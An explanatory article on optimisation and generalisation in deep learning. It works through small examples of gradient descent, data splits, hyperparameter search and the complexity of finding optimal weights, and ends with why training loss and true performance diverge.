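# Training deep networks without a known best solution: generalisation, precision and the choice of hyperparameters

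## What does training a deep network optimise?

Deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots, uses neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input (a photograph, a sentence, a row of measurements) into an output (a label, the next word, a price). A computer trains the network by starting with random weights and repeatedly changing them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on given data.

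For a network of practical size, nobody can say which weights give the lowest loss, or how far a trained network is from them. This matters most where mistakes hurt people, such as in cars and hospitals. Anyone who wants to use a network there may have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. That argument has to be about weights found by a search whose best possible result is unknown.

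### Neurons, layers and the loss

A neuron, the smallest part of a network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a number called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, write this as σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where σ is the activation function and b the bias. Training adjusts the biases in the same way as the weights, and "weights" usually refers to both.

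The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is the most popular activation function, according to *Multilayer Perceptrons* in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning. It returns the larger of its input and 0. For example, suppose a neuron that uses ReLU has weights 2 and −1 and bias −1. The inputs 3 and 1 give a total of 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the neuron outputs 4. The inputs 1 and 3 give 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so it outputs 0. ReLU's slope is 1 for positive totals and 0 for negative ones. Earlier networks often used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve whose slope never exceeds 0.25 and falls almost to 0 for large inputs. Training follows slopes, so it tended to stall where the slope was close to 0.

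A layer is a group of neurons that all receive the same inputs. A deep network is a stack of layers, and each layer after the first receives the outputs of the one before. Without activation functions, the stack could do nothing that a single layer couldn't, just as multiplying by 3 and then by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6.

When the output is a number, the usual loss is half the squared difference between the output and the right answer. The half cancels a 2 that appears later in the algebra. Squaring makes an error of 3 add nine times as much to the loss as an error of 1, so an error in the thousands can swamp all the others. Dive into Deep Learning's *Linear Regression* gives an example with twenty points on the line y = 2x, one of which has had its y value replaced by 10,000, as a typing error might do. The slope with the lowest squared loss is 22.88, while the slope with the lowest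 absolute error is still 2.00. Either slope can be called the best fit, because the two losses measure fit differently.

The training loss is often a stand-in for the real goal. In image and language tasks, people care about something like accuracy, and *Precision Machine Learning* (2022) treats the loss as "just a proxy" for it. One reason to train on a proxy is that the number of correct answers changes in jumps. A slight change to a weight normally leaves that number the same, so it gives no indication of which way to adjust the weight.

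### One weight, worked in full

Suppose the whole model is y = wx, with a single weight w, and the data are two pairs: x = 1 with y = 2, and x = 2 with y = 3. The loss, summed over both pairs, is

L(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 3)²].

Its gradient, which for a single weight is just the slope of the loss curve, is

(w − 2) + 2(2w − 3) = 5w − 8.

The slope is zero at w = 8/5 = 1.6. The curve is a parabola that opens upwards, so this is its only minimum and therefore the global optimum, the weight with the lowest loss. The general formula for a line through the origin, which Dive into Deep Learning also gives, is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x². Here that is (2 + 6)/(1 + 4), again 1.6. The loss at that point is 0.1. It can't reach zero, because no line through the origin passes through both points.

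Gradient descent gets to the same place without solving the equation. It computes the gradient at the current weight and moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new w = old w − learning rate × gradient.

The learning rate sets the size of the step. If w starts at 0, the gradient is −8, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves w to 0.8. There the gradient is −4, so w moves to 1.2. The next two steps take w to 1.4 and 1.5. Each step halves the remaining distance to the minimum at w = 1.6, and the loss falls from 6.5 to 1.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.125.

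How well gradient descent works here depends on the learning rate. Each step multiplies the distance between w and the optimum, 1.6, by 1 − 5 × the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.2, this factor is zero and w reaches the optimum in one step. With 0.5, the factor is −1.5 and w goes from 0 to 4, then −2, then 7, moving further from the optimum each time. Knowing that 0.2 is ideal requires knowing the 5 in the gradient, and anyone who knows the whole gradient formula could have solved the problem with algebra.

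Computing the gradient over ten million examples for every step is very slow. Dive into Deep Learning describes the average over 100 randomly chosen examples as already a usable estimate, so large-scale training uses a small random batch for each step, a method called minibatch stochastic gradient descent. Because the estimate varies between batches, the weights jitter somewhat. At w = 1.6, the first data pair alone has a gradient of −0.4 and the second has +0.4, so together they cancel. A step based on only one of them pushes w off the optimum again, and with a fixed learning rate the weight never quite settles.

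### What many layers take away

In the one-weight example, the loss at any weight w is 0.1 + 2.5(w − 1.6)², so the best weight is 1.6 and the lowest possible loss is 0.1. Knowing this minimum lets us calculate how far the loss at any other weight is above it. At w = 1.2, for example, the loss is 0.5, which is 0.4 above the minimum.

There is no general formula for the best weights of a model that stacks nonlinear layers. Even if the model were linear, its size would be an obstacle, because solving exactly for d weights requires a table of d × d numbers. For a billion weights, that table has a billion billion entries.

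There is also generally no guarantee that training a deep network reaches a global minimum, because the training loss is typically not convex (roughly, not a single bowl), as Petersen and Zech state. Adding one ReLU unit to the example shows the problem. The model becomes y = v × ReLU(ux), with two weights u and v. If u is positive, there are infinitely many global optima, because any pair whose product is 1.6 is optimal, such as 1 and 1.6 or 2 and 0.8. If u is negative, the unit outputs 0 for both data points, and the loss is 6.5. Small changes to either weight don't change the loss, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent stops, even though other weights give a loss of 0.1. This is a flat version of a local minimum, a point where the loss is no higher than at any nearby point but is higher than at some points elsewhere.

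### Training, validation and test data

The loss described so far is measured on the training data. People want the network to generalise, which means giving good results on cases it was not trained on. Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning* distinguishes the goal of an optimisation algorithm, which is to reduce error on the training data, from the goal of deep learning as a whole, which is to reduce error on new data.

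A third data pair brings out the difference. Say x = 3 goes with y = 4.7, and nobody used this pair for fitting. The model y = 1.6x predicts 4.8, which is off by 0.1. Now allow the line a bias as well. The line y = x + 1 passes through both training points exactly and has a training loss of zero, yet at x = 3 it predicts 4 and is off by 0.7. This is overfitting in miniature: a closer fit to the training data with worse results on new data. (One new point proves little, of course. Had it been 4.1, the line with the bias would have won.)

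Nobody can calculate the error on all future cases, because nobody has them. The standard approach is to estimate it on data held back from training, and Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* explains why one held-back set isn't enough. Gradient descent fits each model to the training set, so people who train several models choose the best by comparing them on a second set, the validation set. The chosen model may have done well there partly by luck, which would make its validation score too optimistic, so people use a third set, the test set, for the final measurement. In *Practical Advice*, a course for researchers, Ylipää (2026) strictly rules out using the test data for any learning or decisions.

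Preprocessing can leak information from the test set into training. It's common to rescale the inputs by their mean and spread before training, and *Performance Analysis*, from the French engineering school ESIEE, warns that these two figures have to come from the training set alone. Computing them from all the data lets the test set influence training.

In practice, researchers also follow the rule loosely. Fresh test data cost money, so they reuse the same test sets, and each reuse makes those sets a little more like validation sets. Dive into Deep Learning calls the boundary between the two "worryingly ambiguous" and says that the accuracy figures in its own experiments are really validation figures. Even with fresh data, a test score only estimates results on further cases from the same source as the test data. Conclusions about cases from anywhere else need an extra assumption. A training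 procedure can also return many models that have equal test scores but behave differently in use, which is called underspecification.

### A search inside a search

Gradient descent finds the weights. It doesn't find the learning rate, the number of layers, the size of the batches or the number of steps. These are hyperparameters: somebody fixes them before the run, and gradient descent leaves them alone. Choosing them is a second search wrapped around the first. Stanford CS221's *best practices*, from a university course, lays out the routine in roughly this order:

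1. Split the data into training, validation and test sets.
2. Pick a set of hyperparameters.
3. Run the learning algorithm on the training set, which yields weights.
4. Check the errors on the training and validation sets, then go back to step 2 with other hyperparameters.
5. At the end, measure the error on the test set.

Step 3 is the inner search, which can take millions of small moves. The outer search gets only one result from each complete inner run.

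The one-weight model is small enough to show both searches. The outer search tries four learning rates, and for each one the inner search takes five steps from w = 0. The pair (3, 4.7) is the validation set.

| Learning rate | w after five steps | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.36 | 3.93 | 6.53 |
| 0.1 | 1.55 | 0.106 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 0.100 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 13.75 | 369 | 668 |

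A learning rate of 0.01 is too small to reach the optimum in five steps, and 0.5 diverges. Of the other two rates, the outer search selects 0.1, although 0.2 reached the global optimum of the training loss exactly. With a single validation point, this result is an accident of the numbers, but real hyperparameter searches use the same procedure, and it does not select for the lowest training loss.

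A trained model needs more settings when it is used. A program that flags suspicious scans needs a decision threshold, the score above which it flags a scan, and a text generator needs a rule for how randomly it picks the next word. The configuration of the system consists of the hyperparameters, the thresholds and the settings under which the model runs.

### Three meanings of "precision"

The word "precision" causes a surprising amount of confusion, because different groups of researchers use it for different things.

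In some work, "precision" means closeness to the data or to the exact answer. *Precision Machine Learning* uses it this way for scientific problems, such as recovering an exact formula from measurements, where a small change in the loss can make a big difference. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) uses it the same way and reports that typical training recipes hit "precision barriers" on numerical tasks. Closeness to the training data is more plainly called "fit".

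In computing, precision, or more clearly "numerical precision", is the number of digits that the arithmetic carries. Dive into Deep Learning solves a three-point problem in four software libraries and checks a quantity that is exactly zero in algebra. The libraries return between 2 and 5 ten-millionths because their numbers hold only about seven digits. Engineers often use even fewer digits to save memory and time.

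The word "precision" on its own is best kept for its remaining meaning, the share of a model's positive outputs that are right, because this is the meaning that matters for mistakes. If a program flags 50 scans as showing a tumour and 40 of them do, its precision is 80%. Precision doesn't count the tumours the program missed. If 100 of the scans it checked had tumours, it found 40% of them. This second figure is its coverage, the share of the cases it should handle that it does handle. People who work on detection call it recall, and the matching idea for text generators is breadth.

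Lowering the threshold makes the program flag more scans, so coverage rises or stays level and precision often drops. The Pareto front is the set of possible versions of the program for which neither figure can improve without the other getting worse. The training loss doesn't determine which of these versions to use.

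## Why is the best possible network unknown?

For the model y = wx, algebra gave the best weight, 1.6, and the lowest possible loss, 0.1. People who train deep networks usually know neither. One reason is the shape of the loss, which can have several separate low points and large flat areas. The shape alone is weak evidence that the minimum is hard to find, because many oddly shaped functions are easy to minimise. Stronger evidence comes from complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem needs.

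### A loss with two valleys

Consider a network with two weights in a row and no activation function, so that its output is abx. Its only training example is x = 1 with y = 1, which makes the loss

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give a loss of 0, because the product of the weights is 1 in each case. Their midpoint is (0, 0), where the loss is ½. On a convex function, the value at a midpoint is never above the average of the values at the two ends, which is 0 here. So this loss isn't convex, even though the network has only two weights and computes only a straight line.

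If a convex loss doesn't fall in any direction from some point, that point is a global optimum, so a local check is enough to prove that no better point exists. If the loss isn't convex, the same check proves only that no nearby point is better.

Gradient descent started at the midpoint (0, 0) never moves, because both parts of the gradient, b(ab − 1) and a(ab − 1), are zero there. But (0, 0) isn't a minimum, since moving to (0.1, 0.1) lowers the loss from 0.5 to about 0.49. Moving to (0.1, −0.1) instead raises it to about 0.51. Mathematicians call this a saddle point because the surface curves down in one direction and up in another, like a horse's saddle.

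Gradient descent rarely stops exactly on a saddle point, but it can spend a long time near one. With a starting point of a = b = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, the loss begins at 0.4999 and is still 0.4955 after 20 steps. It then drops to 0.34 after 40 steps and 0.002 after 60. Someone who stopped at step 20 would see an almost flat loss curve and could easily conclude that the network had reached a minimum.

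A dead ReLU unit, like the one in the earlier example y = v × ReLU(ux) with a negative u, is worse, because no slope leads away from it. Dead units are common in some setups. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(ux + c) for inputs x between 0 and 1, and a program draws u and c at random from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve centred on 0). The unit is dead if c and u + c are both negative, since a straight line that is negative at both ends is negative in between. The pair (u, c) is equally likely to point in any direction, and c and u + c are both negative for 135 of the 360 degrees. So 3 in 8 of these units are dead before training starts, and they stay dead because their inputs are the data, which don't change during training.

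### Millions of copies of the same network

Even when a best network exists, it is almost never the only one. Shuffling the ten units in a layer, while keeping each unit's incoming and outgoing weights attached, doesn't change the network's output, because the next layer adds up the same ten contributions in a different order. There are 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders, so a set of best weights with ten different units has 3,628,799 equally good copies. Two such layers give about 13 trillion. ReLU units allow infinitely many more, like the pairs u and v with a product of 1.6 in the earlier example.

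Any of the copies will do, but their existence shows why the loss of a network with hidden units is so rarely convex. For example, two ReLU units with incoming weights 1 and −1 can compute the absolute value of x exactly, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Swapping the units gives weights −1 and 1, which work just as well. The average of the two settings has incoming weights 0 and 0, and that network outputs 0 for every x.

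### How hard is the search?

None of this proves that finding the optimum is hard. The loss ½(ab − 1)² has two valleys, a saddle point and infinitely many optima, but it is easy to minimise because the loss is zero whenever ab = 1. A proof of hardness must cover every possible algorithm, including those nobody has invented yet.

Complexity theorists turn training into a yes-or-no question. Given a network layout, a data set and a threshold, can any weights bring the loss down to the threshold or below? Anyone who could compute the lowest possible loss could answer by comparing it with the threshold. So finding the lowest loss is at least as hard as answering the question.

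They then compare this question with known families of problems. The family NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For example, filling in a large sudoku may take a very long time, but a computer can check a finished grid quickly. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

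In *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) trace NP-hardness results for training back more than three decades. The early results were for networks with yes-or-no outputs. More recent proofs show that training is NP-hard even for a single ReLU neuron with no hidden units, provided that the number of inputs can grow, so the difficulty doesn't depend on depth.

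#### The class ∃ℝ

There is reason to think that exact training is harder still. The relevant family of problems is ∃ℝ (read "exists R"), which *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) defines using questions about whether real numbers exist that satisfy a given collection of polynomial equations and inequalities. A problem belongs to ∃ℝ if a computer can translate it into such a question in polynomial time. It is ∃ℝ-complete if, in addition, every other problem in ∃ℝ can be translated into it in polynomial time.

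For example, the real numbers (3 + √5)/2 and (3 − √5)/2, roughly 2.618 and 0.382, satisfy x + y = 3 and xy = 1, but no real numbers satisfy x + y = 1 and xy = 1. School algebra is enough to show this for two unknowns, but the known general methods take time that grows at least exponentially with the number of unknowns.

Everything in NP is also in ∃ℝ, because an equation like p(p − 1) = 0 forces p to be 0 or 1, and polynomials in such variables can express any logical formula. Canny proved that ∃ℝ lies inside PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers consider it unlikely that ∃ℝ equals NP, but Schaefer and colleagues note that equality "cannot yet be ruled out". Equality is hard to prove because a solution needs a short written form to be checked quickly, and a solution made of real numbers may not have one.

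Abrahamsen and colleagues proved that training is ∃ℝ-complete, but they used a network layout designed to be difficult to train. The network used the identity activation function and left out many possible connections. With all the connections present, the same examples would have been easy to train on.

Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, removed this weakness. They proved that the problem remains ∃ℝ-complete under all of these restrictions at once:

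- the network has a single hidden layer of ReLU units, with every connection between neighbouring layers present;
- it has two inputs and two outputs;
- the number of data points grows only in proportion to the number of hidden units;
- the data contain just 13 different labels (right answers);
- the target loss is zero, so the question is only whether a perfect fit exists.

The restrictions make the theorem stronger, because a general training algorithm would also have to work on this narrow family. Only the number of hidden units has to be free to grow.

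The proof encodes algebraic equations as a data set. Each hidden ReLU unit puts at most one straight crease into the network's output, so a network with m hidden units has at most m creases. Bertschinger and colleagues place data points so that a perfect fit needs all the creases in prescribed positions but leaves one slope free to represent each unknown number. Where the regions belonging to several unknowns overlap, one more data point forces their slopes to satisfy an equation such as x + y = z.

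Encoding products requires a second output. The incoming weights of a hidden unit fix the position of its crease, so both outputs share the same creases, and this can force two slopes to satisfy xy = 1. Sums and equations of this form are enough to express every problem in ∃ℝ, so a fast test for a perfect fit would solve all of them quickly. With only one output, products can't be encoded this way, and the problem is in NP.

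#### Optima that no computer can store

Bertschinger and colleagues used the same construction to prove a result about irrational algebraic numbers, which are irrational roots of polynomials with integer coefficients, such as √2. For any such number, there is a training set of rational numbers that the network can fit perfectly if its weights can involve that number, but not if they must all be rational. Computers ordinarily store each weight with a finite number of digits, which makes every stored weight rational, so no ordinary weight file could contain a global optimum for that training set.

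How much this matters in practice is debatable, since real training never uses exact real numbers. In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) studied the same threshold question with weights restricted to a limited number of bits. They found that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks of any depth, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP. Limiting the bits therefore removes the irrational optima and the extra difficulty of ∃ℝ, but the problem remains NP-hard.

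Gradient descent also cannot prove that no better solution exists, which is probably the plainest reason why the distance to the optimum stays unknown. Many solvers for NP-complete problems can produce what Abrahamsen and colleagues call negative certificates, which are proofs that no solution meets the threshold. When gradient descent reaches a loss of 0.3, it shows that 0.3 is possible, but running it for longer can never prove that 0.2 is impossible.

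#### What the hardness results leave open

Such hardness results concern the worst case. On standard assumptions, no fast algorithm handles every data set, but the data sets in the proofs are carefully arranged, and photographs or sentences may be much easier. Bertschinger and colleagues compare training with the art gallery problem, which is to find the fewest guards who can together see every spot in a building. That problem is also ∃ℝ-complete, yet specialised programs do well on it in practice.

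The theorems about ∃ℝ are also about exact optima. An engineer would be happy with a loss within some small ε of the lowest one, and Abrahamsen and colleagues say that they don't know whether this relaxed problem is equally hard. Bertschinger and colleagues suspect that rounding the weights might bring approximate training into NP but know of no proof. (That wouldn't make it easy. For a single ReLU neuron with many inputs, other researchers have shown that even some kinds of approximation are hard.)

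All these results concern the loss on the training data. Bertschinger and colleagues know of no direct consequence for generalisation, that is, for how hard it is to learn to predict new cases.

### Networks whose optimum is known

Some networks have a known lowest loss. The easiest case is a network with more hidden units than data points, which can fit all the data exactly if no two points have the same input but different answers. The squared loss can't be negative, so a loss of zero is a global optimum.

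The three data pairs used earlier, (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4.7), show how this works. Each ReLU unit bends the line once, and three units are already enough here:

f(x) = 2 × ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) + 0.7 × ReLU(x − 2).

At x = 1 only the first term is active, and it gives 2. At x = 2 the formula gives 4 − 1 = 3, and at x = 3 it gives 6 − 2 + 0.7 = 4.7. The loss is zero, and no search was necessary. The method also works when data points contradict each other. If one pairs x = 1 with 2 and another pairs it with 4, the best output there is the average, 3, and the lowest loss those two points allow is ½(1 + 1) = 1.

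Linear networks, whose layers amount to a single linear one, are another exception. For y = abx and the two original data pairs, every a and b with ab = 1.6 is optimal, and the lowest loss is 0.1, as for y = wx. The optimum is known even though the loss has two valleys and a saddle point. Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, explain that the optimum is also known for fully connected linear networks of any size under the squared loss. A narrow hidden layer only limits how complicated the overall linear function can be, and statisticians have explicit formulas for the best function under such a limit. If some connections are missing, however, the problem can become as hard as any in ∃ℝ.

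Small ReLU networks are also solvable, by a method that Arora, Basu, Mianjy and Mukherjee published in 2018 for networks with one hidden layer and one output. On each data point, a hidden unit is either active, and its output is linear, or inactive, and its output is zero. Fixing which units are active on which data points, and whether each unit's outgoing weight is positive or negative, leaves a convex problem that a computer can solve reliably. The method solves this problem for every pattern and keeps the best answer. The model y = v × ReLU(ux) has two patterns to compare. The lowest loss is 0.1 if the unit is active on both data points and 6.5 if it is inactive on both, which proves that 0.1 is the global optimum.

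The difficulty is that the number of patterns grows quickly. With a single input, a unit with a bias can split 100 data points into active and inactive ones in 200 ways. Ten units have 200¹⁰ combinations, or about 10²³, and more than 10¹⁶ even if the order of the units is ignored. The running time grows exponentially with the number of hidden units and the number of inputs, but only polynomially with the number of data points when those two are fixed.

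Brand and colleagues extended exact training to networks with several layers and several outputs, as long as the network has a fixed size and each hidden neuron feeds at most one other neuron. Ordinary networks don't meet the second condition. It is still unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for every fixed size of ReLU network.

### Does gradient descent reach the optimum anyway?

*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the probability that gradient descent on a ReLU network reaches the lowest training loss approaches 0 as the network grows. The probability falls at least exponentially fast in the width of the first hidden layer and in the number of layers. The theorem covers plain stochastic gradient descent and many of its popular variants, including Adam, which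 adapts the step size for each weight separately.

The cause is dead units. Do and colleagues showed that if at least three units in the first hidden layer are dead, the lowest loss the network can reach is strictly higher than it would be with all units available. They also showed that a large network almost certainly starts with at least three dead units. If each unit has the 3-in-8 chance of being dead worked out above, a layer of ten has three or more dead units 79% of the time. In a layer of fifty, the chance of having fewer than three is about 3 in 100 million. Changing the learning rate makes no difference, because a zero gradient multiplied by any learning rate is still zero.

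Some theorems, however, show that gradient descent brings the training loss down to zero with high probability when a network has far more hidden units than data points. They usually also assume distinct inputs, random starting weights and a small enough learning rate. Because so many weights contribute to the output, each one has to move only a tiny distance, and over such distances the network behaves almost like a model that is linear in its weights. The squared loss of a linear model is convex, so the usual guarantee that gradient descent reaches a global minimum applies again.

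These theorems don't contradict the work of Do and colleagues, because their conditions differ. The non-convergence theorem assumes that the lowest attainable loss is above zero, with a probability that approaches 1 as the network grows. It also assumes distinct inputs, so a network with more hidden units than data points could fit all the data and bring the loss to zero, which would break the first assumption. The data set therefore has to grow along with the network. In the theorems about very wide networks, the data set stays fixed while the network outgrows it. Some units can still die, but enough remain to fit all the data, whereas when there is too much data for a perfect fit, every lost unit worsens the best fit the network can achieve.

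Dead units may not raise the loss much. A layer of 1,000 units with 375 dead ones is in effect a layer of 625, and its best loss could be very close to that of the full layer. The theorem sets no minimum for this gap, and Do and colleagues stress that gradient descent may still succeed by ending at a loss slightly above the lowest one. The simplest version of the theorem also assumes that the biases are drawn at random, like the weights. Many programs instead set all biases to zero. If the inputs range over both sides of zero, no first-layer unit in such a program starts out dead, so the argument as it stands doesn't apply to these runs.

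Results about new data are weaker. *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Do, Jentzen and Riekert, 2025) studied the true risk, the average loss over all the cases that could occur instead of over a training set. For fully connected networks in general, it proved only that the chance of missing the lowest true risk is greater than zero, so the chance could be tiny. For very deep networks, the chance approaches 1, because a network outputs the same value for every input if one entire layer is dead, and more layers mean more opportunities for this. If each of 100 layers had a 5% chance of starting out dead, the chance that all of them were alive would be 0.6%.

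### Nine optimisers on aerial photographs

Coppola, Papa and colleagues (2024), in *Computational issues in Optimization for Deep networks*, trained a network of 4.84 million weights on UC Merced, a collection of 2,100 aerial photographs in 21 classes of land use. They compared nine optimisers, which are algorithms for turning gradients into steps.

The loss was the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class, averaged over the images. It would be zero only if the network gave the right class a probability of exactly 1 every time, which its last layer can only approach. The cross-entropy can't be negative, so a network with a loss of 0.01 is at most 0.01 above the best possible value. This experiment is therefore one of the cases where people can tell that a network is close to a global optimum.

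Eight of the optimisers worked on small batches of images. With default settings and up to 100 passes through the data, five of the eight came close to zero. The ninth, L-BFGS, is an older method that uses the whole data set for every step. It failed on the standard network with ReLU units, apparently because the loss has sharp corners where the gradient isn't defined. Coppola and colleagues therefore also ran it on a smoother version of the network, from ten starting points.

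| Optimiser | Final training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adamax | near zero | 61.3% |
| Nadam | near zero | 61.3% |
| RMSProp | near zero | 60.2% |
| Adam | near zero | 60.0% |
| Stochastic gradient descent | near zero | 59.4% |
| Adagrad | stalled well above zero | 32.7% |
| Adadelta | stalled well above zero | 17.6% |
| FTRL | hardly moved | 4.6% |
| L-BFGS, smoother network | 0.48 to 12.16 | 15.6% to 51.3% |

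Guessing at random would get 1 in 21 right, or 4.8%, so the network trained with FTRL had learned nothing useful. To rule out an unlucky start, Coppola and colleagues ran Adagrad, Adadelta and FTRL from 32 different starting points, and all three stalled every time.

Coppola and colleagues conclude that these optimisers got stuck in local minima, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they stalled. A flat loss curve can also come from a saddle point or from steps that are too small, as in the run from a = b = 0.01. Coppola and colleagues write that the three optimisers failed regardless of their hyperparameters, but they tuned only the five successful methods and left the failing ones at their defaults, including a learning rate of 0.001. They themselves describe FTRL's descent as extremely slow.

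When differences in training loss were large, a lower loss went with better test accuracy. Every optimiser that brought the loss near zero gave better test accuracy than every one that didn't. The link was weaker among the ten L-BFGS runs. The run with the lowest loss, 0.48, classified 49.8% of the test images correctly, while a run with a final loss of 2.80 classified 51.3% correctly. Even the five networks with almost no training loss misclassified about 40% of the test images.

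### The unknown floor for language models

In the image experiment, everyone knew that the loss couldn't go below zero and that it could come very close. For language models, which predict the next piece of a text, even the lowest possible loss is unknown.

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. The loss can't reach zero on new text, because people's choice of words isn't fully predictable. Suppose that after "She ordered a cup of", half of all writers continue with "tea" and half with "coffee". The best possible model gives each a probability of ½, and its average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that gives "tea" 0.8 and "coffee" 0.2 has an average loss of about 0.92. The minimum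 possible average loss, 0.69 in this example, is the entropy of the next token, a measure of how unpredictable it is.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real text. Researchers can measure a model's loss, but this gives only an upper bound on the entropy. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses the loss of a model that sees the previous n tokens to bound the entropy that remains once those tokens are known. If the model reaches a loss of 2, the entropy is at most 2, but it could be 1.9 or 0.9.

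To estimate the floor itself, researchers train models of different sizes, draw a curve through their losses and extend it to infinite size. A common formula, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers choose to match the measured losses. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, so E is the estimated floor.

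Such extrapolations are sensitive to small changes in the measured losses. Suppose that three models, each ten times the size of the last and all trained with plenty of data, have losses of 3.00, 2.80 and 2.64. The improvements are 0.20 and 0.16, so the second is 0.8 times the first. If each further improvement is also 0.8 times the one before, the total improvement over the first model approaches 0.20/(1 − 0.8) = 1, and the loss approaches a floor of 2.0. If the third loss were 2.62 instead, the ratio would be 0.9, the total improvement would approach 2, and the estimated floor would halve to 1.0.

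The best-known estimate has moved too, though by less. Hoffmann and colleagues, who introduced the Chinchilla formula in 2022, put E, the floor on the loss, at 1.69. Two years later, Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed much of the data from a published chart, fitted the same formula and got about 1.82. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the original constants give a loss about 0.25 above the floor, and the revised ones about 0.16. The revised estimate of the room left for improvement is therefore more than a third smaller, even though both fits use the same formula and largely the same data.

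Changing the formula can matter even more. For models trained on computer code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) compares a Chinchilla-type fit, which has a clearly non-zero floor, with a fit of another formula, Farseer, whose floor is close to zero. The paper also offers an argument for the lower value. A long enough stretch of code usually occurs only once in the data, so it has only one continuation there, and a model that can take in enough context would have no uncertainty about what comes next.

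That argument works better for the training data than for new code. A passage that occurs once in the training data has one recorded continuation, but its programmer could have continued it differently, and another programmer might. A model can drive the training loss towards zero by memorising the data, so a low training loss is little evidence of how predictable unseen programs are.

Measuring the entropy directly from text hasn't settled the matter either. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) reviews earlier work in which the estimates converge extremely slowly as the amount of text grows. Researchers don't yet know whether the patterns they see would persist in unlimited text or come from the limited size of their samples.

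E describes the loss with unlimited network size and data, so even an exact value of E wouldn't give the global optimum of any particular network, which is its lowest possible training loss. A real network has a fixed number of weights, which may keep its loss on new text above E. It also has a finite training set and can memorise parts of it, which may let its training loss fall below E. For a large language model, nobody has a way to compute the lowest possible training loss.

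## Why is the lowest training loss not the goal?

A network with almost no training loss can still do badly on new cases, as the experiment with aerial photographs showed.

The loss on new data is the sum of two parts:

loss on new data = training loss + generalisation gap.

The equation holds by definition, because the generalisation gap is the loss on new data minus the training loss. It is useful because lowering either part tends to raise the other. Alabdulmohsin explains in *Towards a Unified Theory of Learning and Information* (2020) that a rich family of models can fit any observations, which makes the training loss small, whereas limiting the family keeps the gap small.

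If someone fixed a model before seeing any data, its average loss on a large sample would be close to its average loss on new cases, by the law of large numbers. This reasoning doesn't apply to the training loss, because training picks the weights that do well on one particular sample. They may do well partly because they match chance patterns in that sample.

### A curve forced through noisy points

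Suppose the true relation is y = x, but every measurement of y is off by 0.5, upwards or downwards at random. Five measurements at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 happen to have alternating errors, so the y values are 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 4.5. The straight line with the lowest squared loss is y = x + 0.1. A polynomial of degree four has five coefficients, just enough to pass through all five points:

y = 0.5 − 4.33x + 6.67x² − 2.67x³ + 0.33x⁴.

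The new data are measurements at x = 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 with the same kind of error. The table gives the average loss, where the loss is again half the squared error.

| Model | Training loss | Generalisation gap | Loss on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Degree-four curve | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The curve has the lowest possible training loss, but its loss on new data is more than twice the line's. To pass through points that lie alternately above and below the true line, the curve has to swing up and down, and it swings too far between them. At x = 0.5 it gives −0.31 instead of 0.5, and at x = 5, just outside the data, it gives 20.5. (Errors in the new measurements, which no model could predict, account for 0.125 of each model's loss on new data.) Averaged over all 32 possible combinations of upward and downward errors, the loss on new data is 0.27 for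 the curve and 0.17 for the line, so the curve's higher loss doesn't depend on the alternating pattern.

A model can also be too inflexible. Hartmann and Richter (2023), in *Transgressing the boundaries*, use the example of 100 noisy points from a sine curve with two full waves. A straight line would miss the waves however many points it was fitted to. Statisticians call this kind of error bias, which arises when no model in the family is close enough to the truth. Variance is the error that comes from having to choose a model using a limited sample. In the textbook picture, adding weights lowers the bias and raises the variance, so a plot of the loss on new data against model size is U-shaped, with the best size at the bottom.

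### Networks that fit random labels

Many networks with far more weights than training examples generalise well, although the textbook picture predicts that they should generalise badly. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether limited capacity could explain this. A network's capacity is roughly the range of data sets it can fit.

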